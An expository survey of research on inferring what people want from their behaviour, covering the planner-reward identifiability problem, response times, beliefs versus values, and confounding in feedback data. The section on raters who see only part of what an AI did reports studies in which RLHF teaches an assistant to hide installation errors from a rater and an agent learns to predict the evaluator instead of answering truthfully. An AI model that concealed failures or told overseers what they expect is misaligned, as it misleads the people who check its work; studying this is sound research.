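Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, they let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. The chess player might want to win, to lose, or to move her knights as often as possible, and for each of these goals there is a planner that produces the moves she makes.

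Watching someone in enough different environments reduces the ambiguity about her rewards if she chooses perfectly, but not if she may err in unknown ways. Suppose someone offers the chess player £100 to win, and she starts winning. She may want the money, or she may dislike both money and winning and be consistently bad at getting what she wants.

If rewards can take any value between −1 and 1, no policy the assistant could follow is reasonably good whatever the person wants. The *regret* of a policy is the difference between the most reward any policy could obtain and the reward this one obtains. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that every policy has at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function.

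To see why, compare any reward function R with its negative, −R. The policy's regret under R plus its regret under −R equals the gap between the best and worst policies under R, so at least one of the two regrets is half the gap or more. Suppose the assistant takes over the woman's games and can win or lose at will. Her reward is 1 for the result she wants and −1 for the other. Always winning gives a regret of 0 per game if she wants to win and 2 if she wants to lose. If the assistant tosses a coin instead, as with the advice about walks, its average regret is 1 whichever result she wants, and no strategy has a lower worst-case regret.

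### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

A planner that ignores the reward function seems contrived, so it is natural to look for the simplest compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then describe three degenerate pairs, which for the chess player are:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her moves regardless.
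- She gets a reward of 1 for whichever move she actually makes and 0 for any other, and her planner picks the move with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets −1 for whichever move she actually makes and 0 for any other, and her planner picks the move with the lowest immediate reward.

A program for any of these degenerate pairs needs only her policy and a few extra lines. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because running the pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most a small constant more complex than the simplest compatible pair. The proof assumes a programming language in which operations such as finding the largest number or flipping a sign are short. Someone could design a language that expresses the sensible pair in a single character, but they would have to know the sensible pair first.

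Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a sensible pair from its opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), because the two sign changes cancel. If the chess player actually wants to win and plays badly, then in the opposite pair she wants to lose and is good at losing. Both pairs predict the same moves, and their programs have almost the same length.

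Even a small difference in complexity could matter, since a standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit. A ten-bit difference would make one pair about 1,000 times as likely as its opposite. But a difference that small depends on the choice of programming language, which has nothing to do with what the woman wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that sensible pairs are much more complex than the degenerate ones. This is a conjecture. A proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", and a good definition would already go most of the way to solving the problem. They give three arguments:

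- A sensible pair has to say how large each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.
- People disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and some participants in a study of risky choices changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A sensible pair therefore contains information about whoever is judging, as well as about the person being judged.
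- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences for a long time, without success.

The argument about biases is not enough by itself, because the policy already contains the effects of those biases. The conjecture requires the sensible pair to contain information that the policy lacks, which the argument about disagreement is meant to show. If the conjecture is false, a sensible pair might be about as simple as the degenerate ones, but a simplicity prior would still give no good reason to prefer it to them or to its opposite.

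Changing the measure of complexity doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate pairs still do well if complexity includes a program's running time. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures that use one of them in some situations and another elsewhere.

### Assumptions that people share

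Most people would guess that the chess player wants to win. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share *normative assumptions* that we did not get from observing behaviour alone: beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would settle the rest.

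This seems like the right response to the theorem, which rules out inference without assumptions about the planner but not inference with modest ones. But we can't detect a mistaken assumption from the data if the right and wrong pairs predict the same behaviour. Language models have learned many human judgements about what other people want, but relying on those judgements is a normative assumption too.

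Knowing how someone reaches a decision can also help. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob, who has been betting confidently, can beat her only with four tens. She calls. She may want his money and have calculated that four tens are unlikely, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and be convinced by his confidence that he will. Someone who could read the algorithm she used, and knew what its variables stood for, could tell which explanation was right, but nobody can yet read a human brain that way.

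In practice, we could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that we would already be relying on many normative assumptions to interpret what she did.

### Learning biases from tasks with known goals

An observer could try to learn a person's planner from tasks where it already knows what she wants, and then use that planner to work out what she wants elsewhere. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) is an early attempt at this. It gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. If the observer assumes that she values short-term rewards too highly, it may conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant acting on that conclusion might delete her draft so that she could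 write it again.

Shah and colleagues simulated people with several biases, such as overconfidence and short-sightedness, moving around a grid with good and bad squares. They trained a neural network to imitate how these simulated people planned in grids where the rewards were known. They then kept the network fixed and searched for the rewards that would make it reproduce the simulated people's behaviour in new grids.

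The method assumes that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. The known rewards exclude the opposite pair. The assumption alone would not, because an observer could still describe a perfect chooser as minimising −R in every task. Shah and colleagues also tried a version without known rewards, which instead assumed that the person was close to optimal.

Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the researchers lost more by replacing an exact planner with a neural network than they gained by learning the bias. That loss may be due more to the neural planners of 2019 than to the idea. A more lasting problem is that somebody has to supply the known rewards. We might watch the chess player in a tournament with prize money, see that she overlooks attacks by bishops, and treat the same oversight in her casual games as a mistake. But this assumes that she wants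 the prize and makes the same kinds of mistake in both settings. Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

If the observer knows a person's bias, it can help the observer infer what she wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her behaviour does not show which she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals her preference.

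### Response times

Observers can also record how long people take to choose. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, point out that a computer can log this without disturbing anyone. They use a *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold, a, in favour of one of them. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the difference in reward, r. If Y is 1 when she picks the first option and −1 when she picks the second, and T is the time she takes, then

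P(Y = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ar)) and E[T] = a tanh(ar) / r.

If a = 1, then r = E[Y] / E[T], so the observer can divide the person's average choice by her average time to find how strongly she prefers one option.

| Difference in reward (a = 1) | How often she picks the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

An observer who sees only her choices has to collect enough data to count her rare exceptions. One who also sees her decision times can tell much sooner, because she decides about twice as fast when the difference is 4. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear reward functions, the error of the usual choice-only method grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method grows only polynomially.

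Response times may also help us learn things that we can't learn from choices alone. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) considers a model that adapts to new people by reading examples of their choices, without further training. The paper shows that such a model can't adapt correctly to every new reward function if it sees only choices, but that adding response times removes this obstacle. The method assumes several independent people who share the same reward function.

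Both results depend on the drift-diffusion model. If the observer doesn't know the threshold a, which reflects how cautious the person is, it can recover only r/a. It also has to subtract the time she spends taking in the options, which may vary with the text when the options are written. Outside the laboratory, she may also respond slowly for reasons unrelated to the choice, such as her phone ringing.

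Response times also don't overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. If a person's rewards were the opposite of what they seemed, and her evidence drifted towards the option she liked less, she would make the same choices at the same speeds. An observer can infer the strength of her preference from the times only by first assuming that she tends to choose what she prefers.

### When the assumed planner is wrong

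Most methods assume a planner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows which mistakes in this assumption are harmless. Which ones are harmless depends on whether the observer wants to know only the person's best policies or how all policies compare.

| Planner the observer assumes | Mistakes that don't affect the best policies | Mistakes that don't affect the ranking of all policies |
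|---|---|---|
| Perfect chooser | None | None, and the data rarely determine the ranking anyway |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if she sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximises reward plus a bonus for varied choices | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus |

If an observer assumes the chess player is perfect and she loses her queen, it must conclude that losing the queen was a good move by her standards. An observer that assumes Boltzmann rationality can cope with blunders, as long as her most common move in each position is the best one. But if she usually grabs a pawn she should leave alone, it will conclude that grabbing the pawn serves her goals. The Boltzmann assumption therefore handles occasional mistakes much better than habitual ones, and many of the biases psychologists document are habitual.

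The paper proves that, under all three assumptions, even an arbitrarily small mistake about the discount rate or the transition probabilities can lead to an error of about 0.5 or more, measured as the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose the woman who gets 2 from each walk and nothing from being fit has a discount rate of 0.9, but the observer thinks it is 0.89. If the observer applies potential shaping at 0.89, with a potential of 1,000 for the fit state and 0 for the unfit state, the resulting reward function fits her behaviour perfectly at that rate. At her true rate, it undervalues every day that leads to fitness by 10. An assistant that used it would calculate that resting is better than walking by 8.

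This worst case needs rewards of up to 1,000 to explain a walk worth 2. As with the scratch cards, the problem is less serious for an observer that can rule out such large numbers. The paper also proves that small errors in the observed policy can badly mislead an observer that assumes Boltzmann rationality. But that proof relies on people who care very little about anything, whom the paper suggests excluding.

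### People who change their minds

Knowing the planner doesn't always solve the problem. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) study people whose preferences change as a reward gets closer. Exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, never causes such changes, but behavioural research suggests that *hyperbolic* discounting, which divides the reward by 1 + kt, describes people better.

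In their example, with k = 1, buying a gym membership has a utility of −1, exercising has a utility of −16, and the benefits of exercise have a utility of 30. At home, a woman values buying the membership and exercising at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she prefers this to doing nothing. Once she has bought the membership, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

Her behavior depends on how she deals with this conflict. If she is *resolute*, she sticks to her original plan and exercises. If she is *naive*, she buys the membership and then goes home. If she is *sophisticated*, she foresees that she won't exercise and never buys the membership, so she behaves just like someone who gets nothing from exercise.

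Skalse and Abate prove that the problem remains when people choose noisily, even if the observer knows which of the three types the person is and exactly how she discounts. In almost any environment where every episode must end, for any reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different best policies under ordinary discounting at rate γ, unless γ equals her discount for a reward one step away (½ in the gym example). An assistant designed to plan for her more consistently than she does might therefore be unable to determine which plan to choose.

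Even with the correct reward function, the assistant would have to decide whether her view at home or her view at the gym should count. Her behaviour shows that the two views conflict, but not which is right.

### How people judge what they are shown

Asking people to compare stretches of behaviour also requires an assumption about how they judge, usually that they add up the rewards within each stretch. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this seems wrong. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit, and the other shows a car that avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second clip contains damage, so the sum of rewards favours the first, but most people would probably prefer the second.

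Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a stretch of behavior by its regret, which is how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. They prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine which policies are best. This holds whether or not the judge makes random errors, and even if the observer doesn't know the discount rate.

Comparisons between stretches of behavior based on the sum of their rewards don't always determine the best policy. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal. Adding 2 to each reward doesn't change comparisons between stretches of equal length, but the robot now gains a point per step, so its best policy is never to reach the goal. If each stretch is only one step long, as in the best-known uses of this method to train language models, the comparisons also contain no information about the discount rate.

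Knox and colleagues also collected comparisons from people in a simulated delivery task. The regret model predicted their answers better, and the reward functions learned with it led to policies that served people's preferences better. The model assumes that judges can recognise good decisions, which is less plausible when they lack expertise, as when a weak chess player has to say which of two moves was the mistake.

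Regret-based answers also hide differences due to potential shaping, which answers based on sums would reveal, because shaping doesn't change how far an action falls short of the best one. The woman who enjoys walks and the woman who hates them but wants to be fit would give identical answers if they judged by regret. Knox and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the learned reward function produces the best policies in the environment where people made the comparisons, but not that it is safe to use in another.

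### People who are still learning

So far, we have assumed that the planner stays the same over time, but the chess player may be a beginner who is improving. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can't in general recover a learner's reward numbers. Their proof needs only a learner who picks the same option every time. She may value only that option, or she may value all the options equally and have no reason to switch. Both reward functions fit her choices, so at every step, any guess must be wrong by a fixed amount about at least one of them.

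The observer can still act well on her behalf by copying her, even if her situation changes from step to step. If it repeats whatever she last did in each state, its total loss will exceed hers by at most the number of states. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that knowing only her best actions may not be very useful in practice, because we may want a reward function that still works in a different environment.

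They also work out how quickly the observer can recover a Boltzmann-rational learner's reward numbers. If the errors in the learner's own estimates add up to about √T over T steps, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster than √T, so its average error shrinks towards zero.

The guarantee weakens if she rarely chooses some options, because the error bound involves dividing by the probability of the least popular one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that an observer can predict her eventual choice probabilities without this penalty, but they have not proved it. They also admit that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to calculate the value of every action exactly, which real people can't do.

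## Separating what people want from what they believe and perceive

A woman leaves home with an umbrella. She may expect rain, or she may think rain unlikely but greatly dislike getting wet. Suppose that carrying the umbrella lowers her utility by 1, getting wet lowers it by w, and she believes it will rain with probability p. She takes the umbrella if pw is more than 1. This product is 2 both when p = 0.5 and w = 4 and when p = 0.05 and w = 40, so she behaves the same way in either case.

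An assistant with a better weather forecast needs to know which description is right. If the true chance of rain today is 5%, a woman with w = 4 should leave the umbrella at home, because her expected loss without it is 0.2, less than the 1 she loses by carrying it. A woman with w = 40 should take it. An assistant that only copied their past behaviour would give both women the same advice.

A person's beliefs are part of her planner, so separating them from what she wants is a case of the planner–reward problem. It is easier than the general case because an observer can often find out what she believes by asking her or checking what information she had.

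### How economists handle beliefs

Economists usually assume that people's beliefs are correct, which they call *rational expectations*. Manski (2004) argues in *Measuring Expectations* that this assumption is often implausible and that data on choices alone can't replace it. One of his examples is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers another player part of a sum of money. If the other player accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If not, neither gets anything. The table applies Manski's formulas to a sum of £12. The fair-minded proposer maximises the product of the two players' payoffs.

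| Proposer's belief about the chance of acceptance | Offer if she wants money only for herself | Offer if she is fair-minded |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for £0 to 100% for £6 | £3 | £6 |
| Rises from 0% for £0 to 100% for £6 | £6 | £6 |
| Rises from 0% for £0 to 100% for £12 | £6 | £8 |

Four of these six proposers offer an even split, but two of the four care only about their own money. An even split therefore doesn't show that a proposer cares about fairness, though experimenters have often taken it as evidence of that.

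The same problem affects research on why young people go to college. One study assumed that students expect to earn what earlier graduates earned on average, while another assumed that they know how their own ability will affect their income. Manski showed that if students ignore their ability when estimating their future earnings, a researcher who assumes otherwise may conclude that they don't care about earnings. He also pointed out that students with rational expectations would have to know the answer to a question that labour economists still argue about.

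His solution is to ask people for probabilities, such as their chance of losing their job in the next year, and combine the answers with records of their choices. Economists have increasingly done this in surveys since the early 1990s. In the umbrella example, an answer of "about 5%" would, if accurate, show that the woman hates getting wet. In a later review, Manski urged researchers to also measure how people revise their expectations after a surprise.

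Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of the method, which learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. A driver who avoids a road may dislike its hills or wrongly expect a traffic jam. A method that assumes drivers have accurate beliefs would infer a dislike of the road in either case.

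Tasks with known goals can reveal people's beliefs as well as their biases. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier studies that used such tasks to estimate people's beliefs about how the world works. Without known rewards, beliefs are hard to recover too. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that an AI system's behaviour only partially identifies its model of the world, so an observer may be able to narrow down what the system will do in new conditions but not predict it exactly.

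### Why bets do not always reveal beliefs

An observer could watch the woman bet instead of asking her what she believes. Suppose she is indifferent between a bet that pays £10 if it rains and a bet that pays £10 if it stays dry. Decision theorists traditionally conclude that she thinks rain has a probability of ½. But this assumes that £10 is worth the same to her whether or not it rains. If the money is worth twice as much to her in the rain, because she would need a taxi, her indifference implies that she thinks rain has a probability of only ⅓, since ⅓ × 2 = ⅔ × 1.

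Decision theorists call this the problem of *state-dependent utility*. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short proof that watching more bets doesn't help. Suppose a person believes that each state s has probability p(s), and values a payoff x at u(x) in every state. Choose any other probabilities q(s), as long as neither p(s) nor q(s) is ever zero, and suppose that x is worth (p(s)/q(s))u(x) in state s. Then

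q(s) × (p(s)/q(s))u(x) = p(s)u(x),

so every possible bet has the same expected value as before. A person with the new beliefs and the new values makes exactly the same choices as the original one.

This separation matters when we want to combine one person's values with someone else's beliefs. Drèze gives the example of medicine, where people often say that decisions should reflect the doctor's probabilities and the patient's utility. An assistant with a better forecast than its user is in a similar position to the doctor.

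Drèze showed in 2018 how actions and new information can separate what someone wants from what he believes. In his example, a sailor plans to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm is building. He may cross safely, suffer minor damage, or lose his mast. Taking on a volunteer crew would make him less likely to lose the mast and more likely to suffer only minor damage, without affecting the chance of a storm. Suppose someone promises him one prize for minor damage and another for losing the mast, and adjusts the amounts until taking on the crew is exactly as attractive to him as it was without the prizes. The crew only shifts probability from one of these outcomes to the other, so the two prizes must be worth the same to him. His bets with those prizes then show how likely he thinks each outcome is. A forecast of the storm's path can do the same for "storm" and "no storm", because its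 probabilities come from the weather office instead of from him.

The method works only if the crew doesn't change how the sailor feels about the outcomes themselves, and Drèze accepts that its full conditions will often fail. Someone also has to offer the sailor the prizes, so the method involves more than watching what he would have done anyway. Baccelli argues that choices can sometimes reveal beliefs even when people have no influence over events, but his argument applies to people who do not maximise expected utility, and it needs further assumptions.

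### Learning from decisions under uncertainty

If the observer does know what someone believes, that person's uncertainty makes her preferences easier to infer. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) study *inverse decision theory*, which infers how a person weighs two kinds of mistake from a series of yes-or-no decisions. For the woman in our example, the two mistakes are carrying her umbrella on a dry day and leaving it at home on a wet one.

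Each of the four combinations of decision and weather can have a different loss, but Laidlaw and Russell show that her best decision rule depends on only one number, c, which lies between 0 and 1 and is higher the more she minds acting unnecessarily. She does best to act whenever the probability of the event is at least c. With the values given above, c = 1/w, so she takes the umbrella once the chance of rain reaches 25% if w = 4, or 2.5% if w = 40.

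Suppose she takes the umbrella whenever the forecast is 30% or more and leaves it whenever the forecast is 20% or less. Then c is between 0.2 and 0.3, and getting wet is between 3.3 and 5 times as bad for her as carrying the umbrella. If every forecast were 0% or 100%, she would take the umbrella on the same days whether w was 4 or 40. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can recover c when the right decision is always obvious.

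They also calculate how many decisions the observer needs. To find c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to see

log(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how often the probabilities she faces fall close to her threshold. If forecasts are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, 74 days are enough to find a threshold of 0.25 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. No method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor.

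The approach also allows for some mistakes. Suppose an emergency doctor decides whether to treat patients for heart attacks by looking only at their blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, it can use those two measurements to work out how likely a heart attack is and find her threshold as before. If it doesn't know which measurements she uses, it can still recover the threshold under an extra technical condition, but the number of decisions it needs to observe grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. If it knows only that her decisions are close to optimal, even unlimited data may not be enough to recover the threshold.

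All of these results assume that the observer knows the true probabilities and that the decision-maker uses them correctly, at least for the information she considers. Suppose the woman with w = 4 thinks rain is twice as likely as the forecast says. She will start taking her umbrella when the forecast reaches 12.5%, and the observer will conclude that w = 8. Inverse decision theory therefore doesn't separate beliefs from desires by itself. Laidlaw and Russell suggest using it to check whether a doctor applies the same threshold to patients with and without insurance, but an apparent difference could also come from the doctor's mistaken beliefs about one of the groups. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that people maximise expected utility, which they acknowledge may not be true.

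### Raters who see only part of what an AI did

Beliefs also matter when people judge an AI system's work. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare outputs, developers train a reward model to predict the raters' choices, and the AI system learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A rater can judge only what she believes the system did, but the standard method treats her choice as a judgement of what it actually did.

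*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that must install two programs while a rater sees only a log. It can attempt the second installation normally, attempt it with error messages turned off, or skip it. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or failed and hid the error. If she thinks a hidden error is unlikely, RLHF will teach the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the assistant gets a better score by making her overestimate its work.

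A rater who is too suspicious causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message in the log by default, and the rater suspects that the assistant skipped it. The assistant then learns to print long logs that she would rather not read. This is *overjustification*, where the system does worse work to stop the rater from underestimating it. Lang and colleagues prove that when what happened fully determines what the rater sees, any suboptimal policy that RLHF prefers to an optimal one must show at least one of these two faults.

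*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about agents that answer questions. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the agent can learn how those mistakes arise, a sufficiently capable agent will generalise in an undesirable way. For example, it may learn to predict the evaluator's opinion instead of giving the true answer.

Developers might be able to avoid this by taking the rater's beliefs into account. Let G list the value of each thing that might have happened. Let B be a table that gives, for each thing the rater might see, the probability she assigns to each possible explanation. Her choices reveal the product BG, up to a constant. If she sees everything, BG equals G, and developers don't need a separate model of her beliefs. If she sees only part of what happened, they need to know B to recover G, and even that may not be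 enough.

Suppose the log shows that the second installation succeeded, but would look the same whether or not the assistant had turned off error messages. The rater thinks there is an 80% chance that it hadn't. If she values what she sees at 5, both kinds of success may be worth 5 to her. But her choices would also fit values of 0 for an ordinary success and 25 for a success with error messages turned off, since 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 25 = 5. An assistant trained on the second pair of values would turn off error messages every time. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best in the environment where the rater gave her feedback.

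In the example with the long logs, by contrast, knowing B is enough to determine G up to a constant. Lang and colleagues tested both examples with simulated raters. Standard RLHF did not find the best policy in any of the four cases, while a version that used the rater's true beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of those three to luck, because the feedback had left the values ambiguous. They also prove that when there is no such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

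Nobody could write down a real rater's beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that she thinks in terms of a limited number of features. They discuss an early experiment in which raters rewarded a simulated robot hand that seemed to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. If developers knew that a rater believed the hand was holding the ball, they could conclude that she valued grasping, and reward the robot for actually grasping the ball.

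Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs about what she sees vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. If she cares about both grasping and smooth movement, but believes that every grasp she sees is smooth and no other movement is, her ratings show only how much she values the two together. Developers don't need to know her exact features if they have a broader model that can represent every set of values and ratings the true one allows and that leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they have not tested this.

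Sometimes the learner can't see everything. A chatbot sees what a user types but has to estimate her goals and how she interprets its answers. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, show how errors in those estimates affect the rewards it learns. More comparisons from people shrink one part of the error but don't remove the part that comes from the learner's inaccurate model of what it can't see. Their guarantee also requires conditions that stop mistakes about hidden states from growing over time.

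### Close calls and hidden differences

Even a rater who can see everything may miss something important. Suppose she compares two equally fluent medical answers, one of which contains a dangerous dosing mistake. If she reads quickly, she may pick each answer about half the time. A standard reward model trained on her choices would then give the two answers almost equal scores.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, represents this by writing the log odds that a rater prefers one answer as

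η + βΔ,

where Δ is the difference in value she would find if she considered everything relevant, β is how much attention she pays to it, and η is any tendency to favour an answer for other reasons, such as its position or format. If η = 0, a difference of 0.1 with β = 1 and a difference of 1 with β = 0.1 both lead her to choose the better answer 52.5% of the time. Xing proves that comparisons alone can't generally separate value, attention and default tendencies, however many comparisons there are.

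Uneven attention can produce the wrong ranking even when most raters are right about every pair. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and the difference between B and C is the easiest to notice. Raters choose A over B 52% of the time, A over C 52%, and B over C 62%. If they see each pair equally often, the standard model ranks B first, because B wins 110 comparisons for every 104 that A wins.

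Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from pairs of language models. The votes contained inconsistencies that no single score per model could explain, and these were larger than chance would produce. Uneven attention would cause such inconsistencies, but so could differences in what voters want. In a separate set of visual comparisons, some people were about six times as sensitive to differences as others, and their response times contained information about the size of the differences that their individual choices did not. Collecting more data of the same kind is an inefficient remedy for inattention, because halving β roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to tell which option is better, and if β is zero, no number is enough.

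### People who misperceive their own results

A person may also misjudge what happens to her, as the biased user does in Biechy and colleagues' model. This user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail. She updates her beliefs about each option by Bayes' rule and chooses by *Thompson sampling*. She draws a random guess of each option's success rate from her beliefs and picks the option with the highest guess, so she still sometimes tries options she knows little about. The observer sees her choices, but not whether they succeed or how she perceives the results.

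Her chances of seeing a success as a success (u) and a failure as a success (v) determine how often an option seems to her to succeed:

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

In one of the paper's examples, u = 0.75 and v = 0.15:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate (μ) | 20% | 50% | 60% | 35% |
| Success rate she experiences (ν) | 27% | 45% | 51% | 36% |

Her choices therefore match those of an unbiased user whose options truly succeed at the rates in the second row. In any round, if the two users have had the same experiences so far, they have the same beliefs, so they choose each option with the same probability. The option is also equally likely to seem successful to both.

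This bias may not do much harm, because option 3 still seems best. But if u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, an option that succeeds 60% of the time seems to succeed 50% of the time, while one that succeeds 20% of the time seems to succeed 70%. She will come to prefer the worse option, and an observer who sees only her choices can't tell that it's worse.

Biechy and colleagues simulated 10,000 users of each type for up to 800 rounds. Two kinds of trained classifier and the theoretically best rule all identified the biased users with 0.500 accuracy, the same as guessing. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, did no better. In this case, an observer who could also see whether each choice succeeded could tell the users apart without intervening. Biechy and colleagues suggest that data from many users in the same environment might help too, although the problem can remain if the users' environments vary without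 restriction.

They also study *confirmation bias*. In their model, a biased user always recognises a success, but the more confident she is in an option, the more likely she is to mistake its failure for a success. In one version, she notices a quarter of failures if she expects the option to succeed half the time, but only one in 400 if she expects it to succeed 95% of the time.

This can trap her, because each failure she mistakes for a success makes her more confident and so less likely to notice the next one. Biechy and colleagues prove that, if her starting beliefs about the other options are not too optimistic, she has a positive probability of choosing an inferior option for ever. In simulations with four options, biased users' losses relative to always choosing the best option were 17 times those of unbiased users after 1,000 rounds.

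Whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias is still an open question, but an observer can detect it by intervening. The observer picks an option the user is already confident in and makes it fail repeatedly. An unbiased user learns that the option no longer works and stops choosing it. A user with strong confirmation bias mistakes the failures for successes and keeps choosing it. In one version of the test, the user has to keep choosing the option. In the other, she chooses freely, and the option fails whenever she picks it.

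| | She has to keep choosing the option | She chooses freely |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds needed to identify 95% of users correctly | 16 | 27 |
| Average number of forced failures for an unbiased user | 16.1 | 9.6 |

Biechy and colleagues had proved only that 260 rounds would be enough for the version without free choice. Free choice makes the test slower but spares unbiased users, who soon stop picking the failing option. The test with free choice also works less well when the bias is weaker, because biased users then notice more of the failures and stop picking that option too. At one weaker setting, the version without free choice still needed only about 24 rounds, but the one with free choice did not reach the target within 600.

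Forced failures can't expose every fixed bias. Suppose a user misses half of her successes but always recognises a failure (u = 0.5 and v = 0). She behaves like an unbiased user whose options succeed half as often, and since both recognise every forced failure, they respond in the same way. Forced successes should distinguish them, because only the biased user would miss some, but the paper analyses only forced failures. If v is greater than 0, forced failures affect the two users differently, but Biechy and colleagues don't calculate how many forced failures an observer would need to tell them apart.

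The tests also assume that the observer knows what kinds of bias are possible, but real people may have habits or changing goals that the model leaves out. All the users were simulated. When Qwen3-4B played a user, it reported up to 35% of failures as successes after a history that made it confident. This resembles confirmation bias but is much weaker than the bias in the main tests. When Qwen3-4B observed the forced failures instead, its confidence scores ranked biased users above unbiased ones up to 92% of the time, but its yes-or-no answers were right at most 68% of the time. Biechy and colleagues expect that even 16 failures in a row would frustrate real users or drive them away, and they say that developers should never fabricate results outside low-stakes studies that participants have consented to.

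## Hidden common causes in behaviour and feedback data

In the model of Biechy and colleagues, the user's perception misleads the observer. But a learner can also misjudge the values of someone who perceives everything correctly, if what she values always comes with something she doesn't care about.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a box big enough for toys. A person compares clips of the robot. Every comparison involves a large red box and a small blue one, and she always prefers the clip with the large red box. A reward model can fit all her answers by giving high scores to red things. If the robot later has to choose between a large blue box and a small red one, the model may wrongly give the small red one a higher score.

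### What people would have preferred

Statisticians analyse such problems in terms of *potential outcomes*, the results that each possible treatment would have for the same person. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, apply this idea to a person who compares a language model's answers. The treatment is the prompt x and the two answers, y and y′, that she sees. Her potential outcome L(x; y, y′) is 1 if she would prefer y and 0 if she would prefer y′. She has a potential outcome for every possible comparison, but the data contain only those for the comparisons she saw.

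The learner wants to know E[L(x; y, y′)], the share of people who would prefer y if everyone made this comparison. Three conditions together allow passive data to answer that:

- *Consistency*: the recorded label is the person's potential outcome for the texts she actually saw. A software error that swapped the two answers would violate this.
- *No unrecorded confounders*: which texts people see is independent of what they would prefer.
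- *Overlap*, or *positivity*: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

The calculation then takes two steps:

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L(x; y, y′) | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′].

The first step holds because the people who saw this comparison have the same preferences, on average, as everyone else. The second follows from consistency. Overlap guarantees that somebody saw the comparison.

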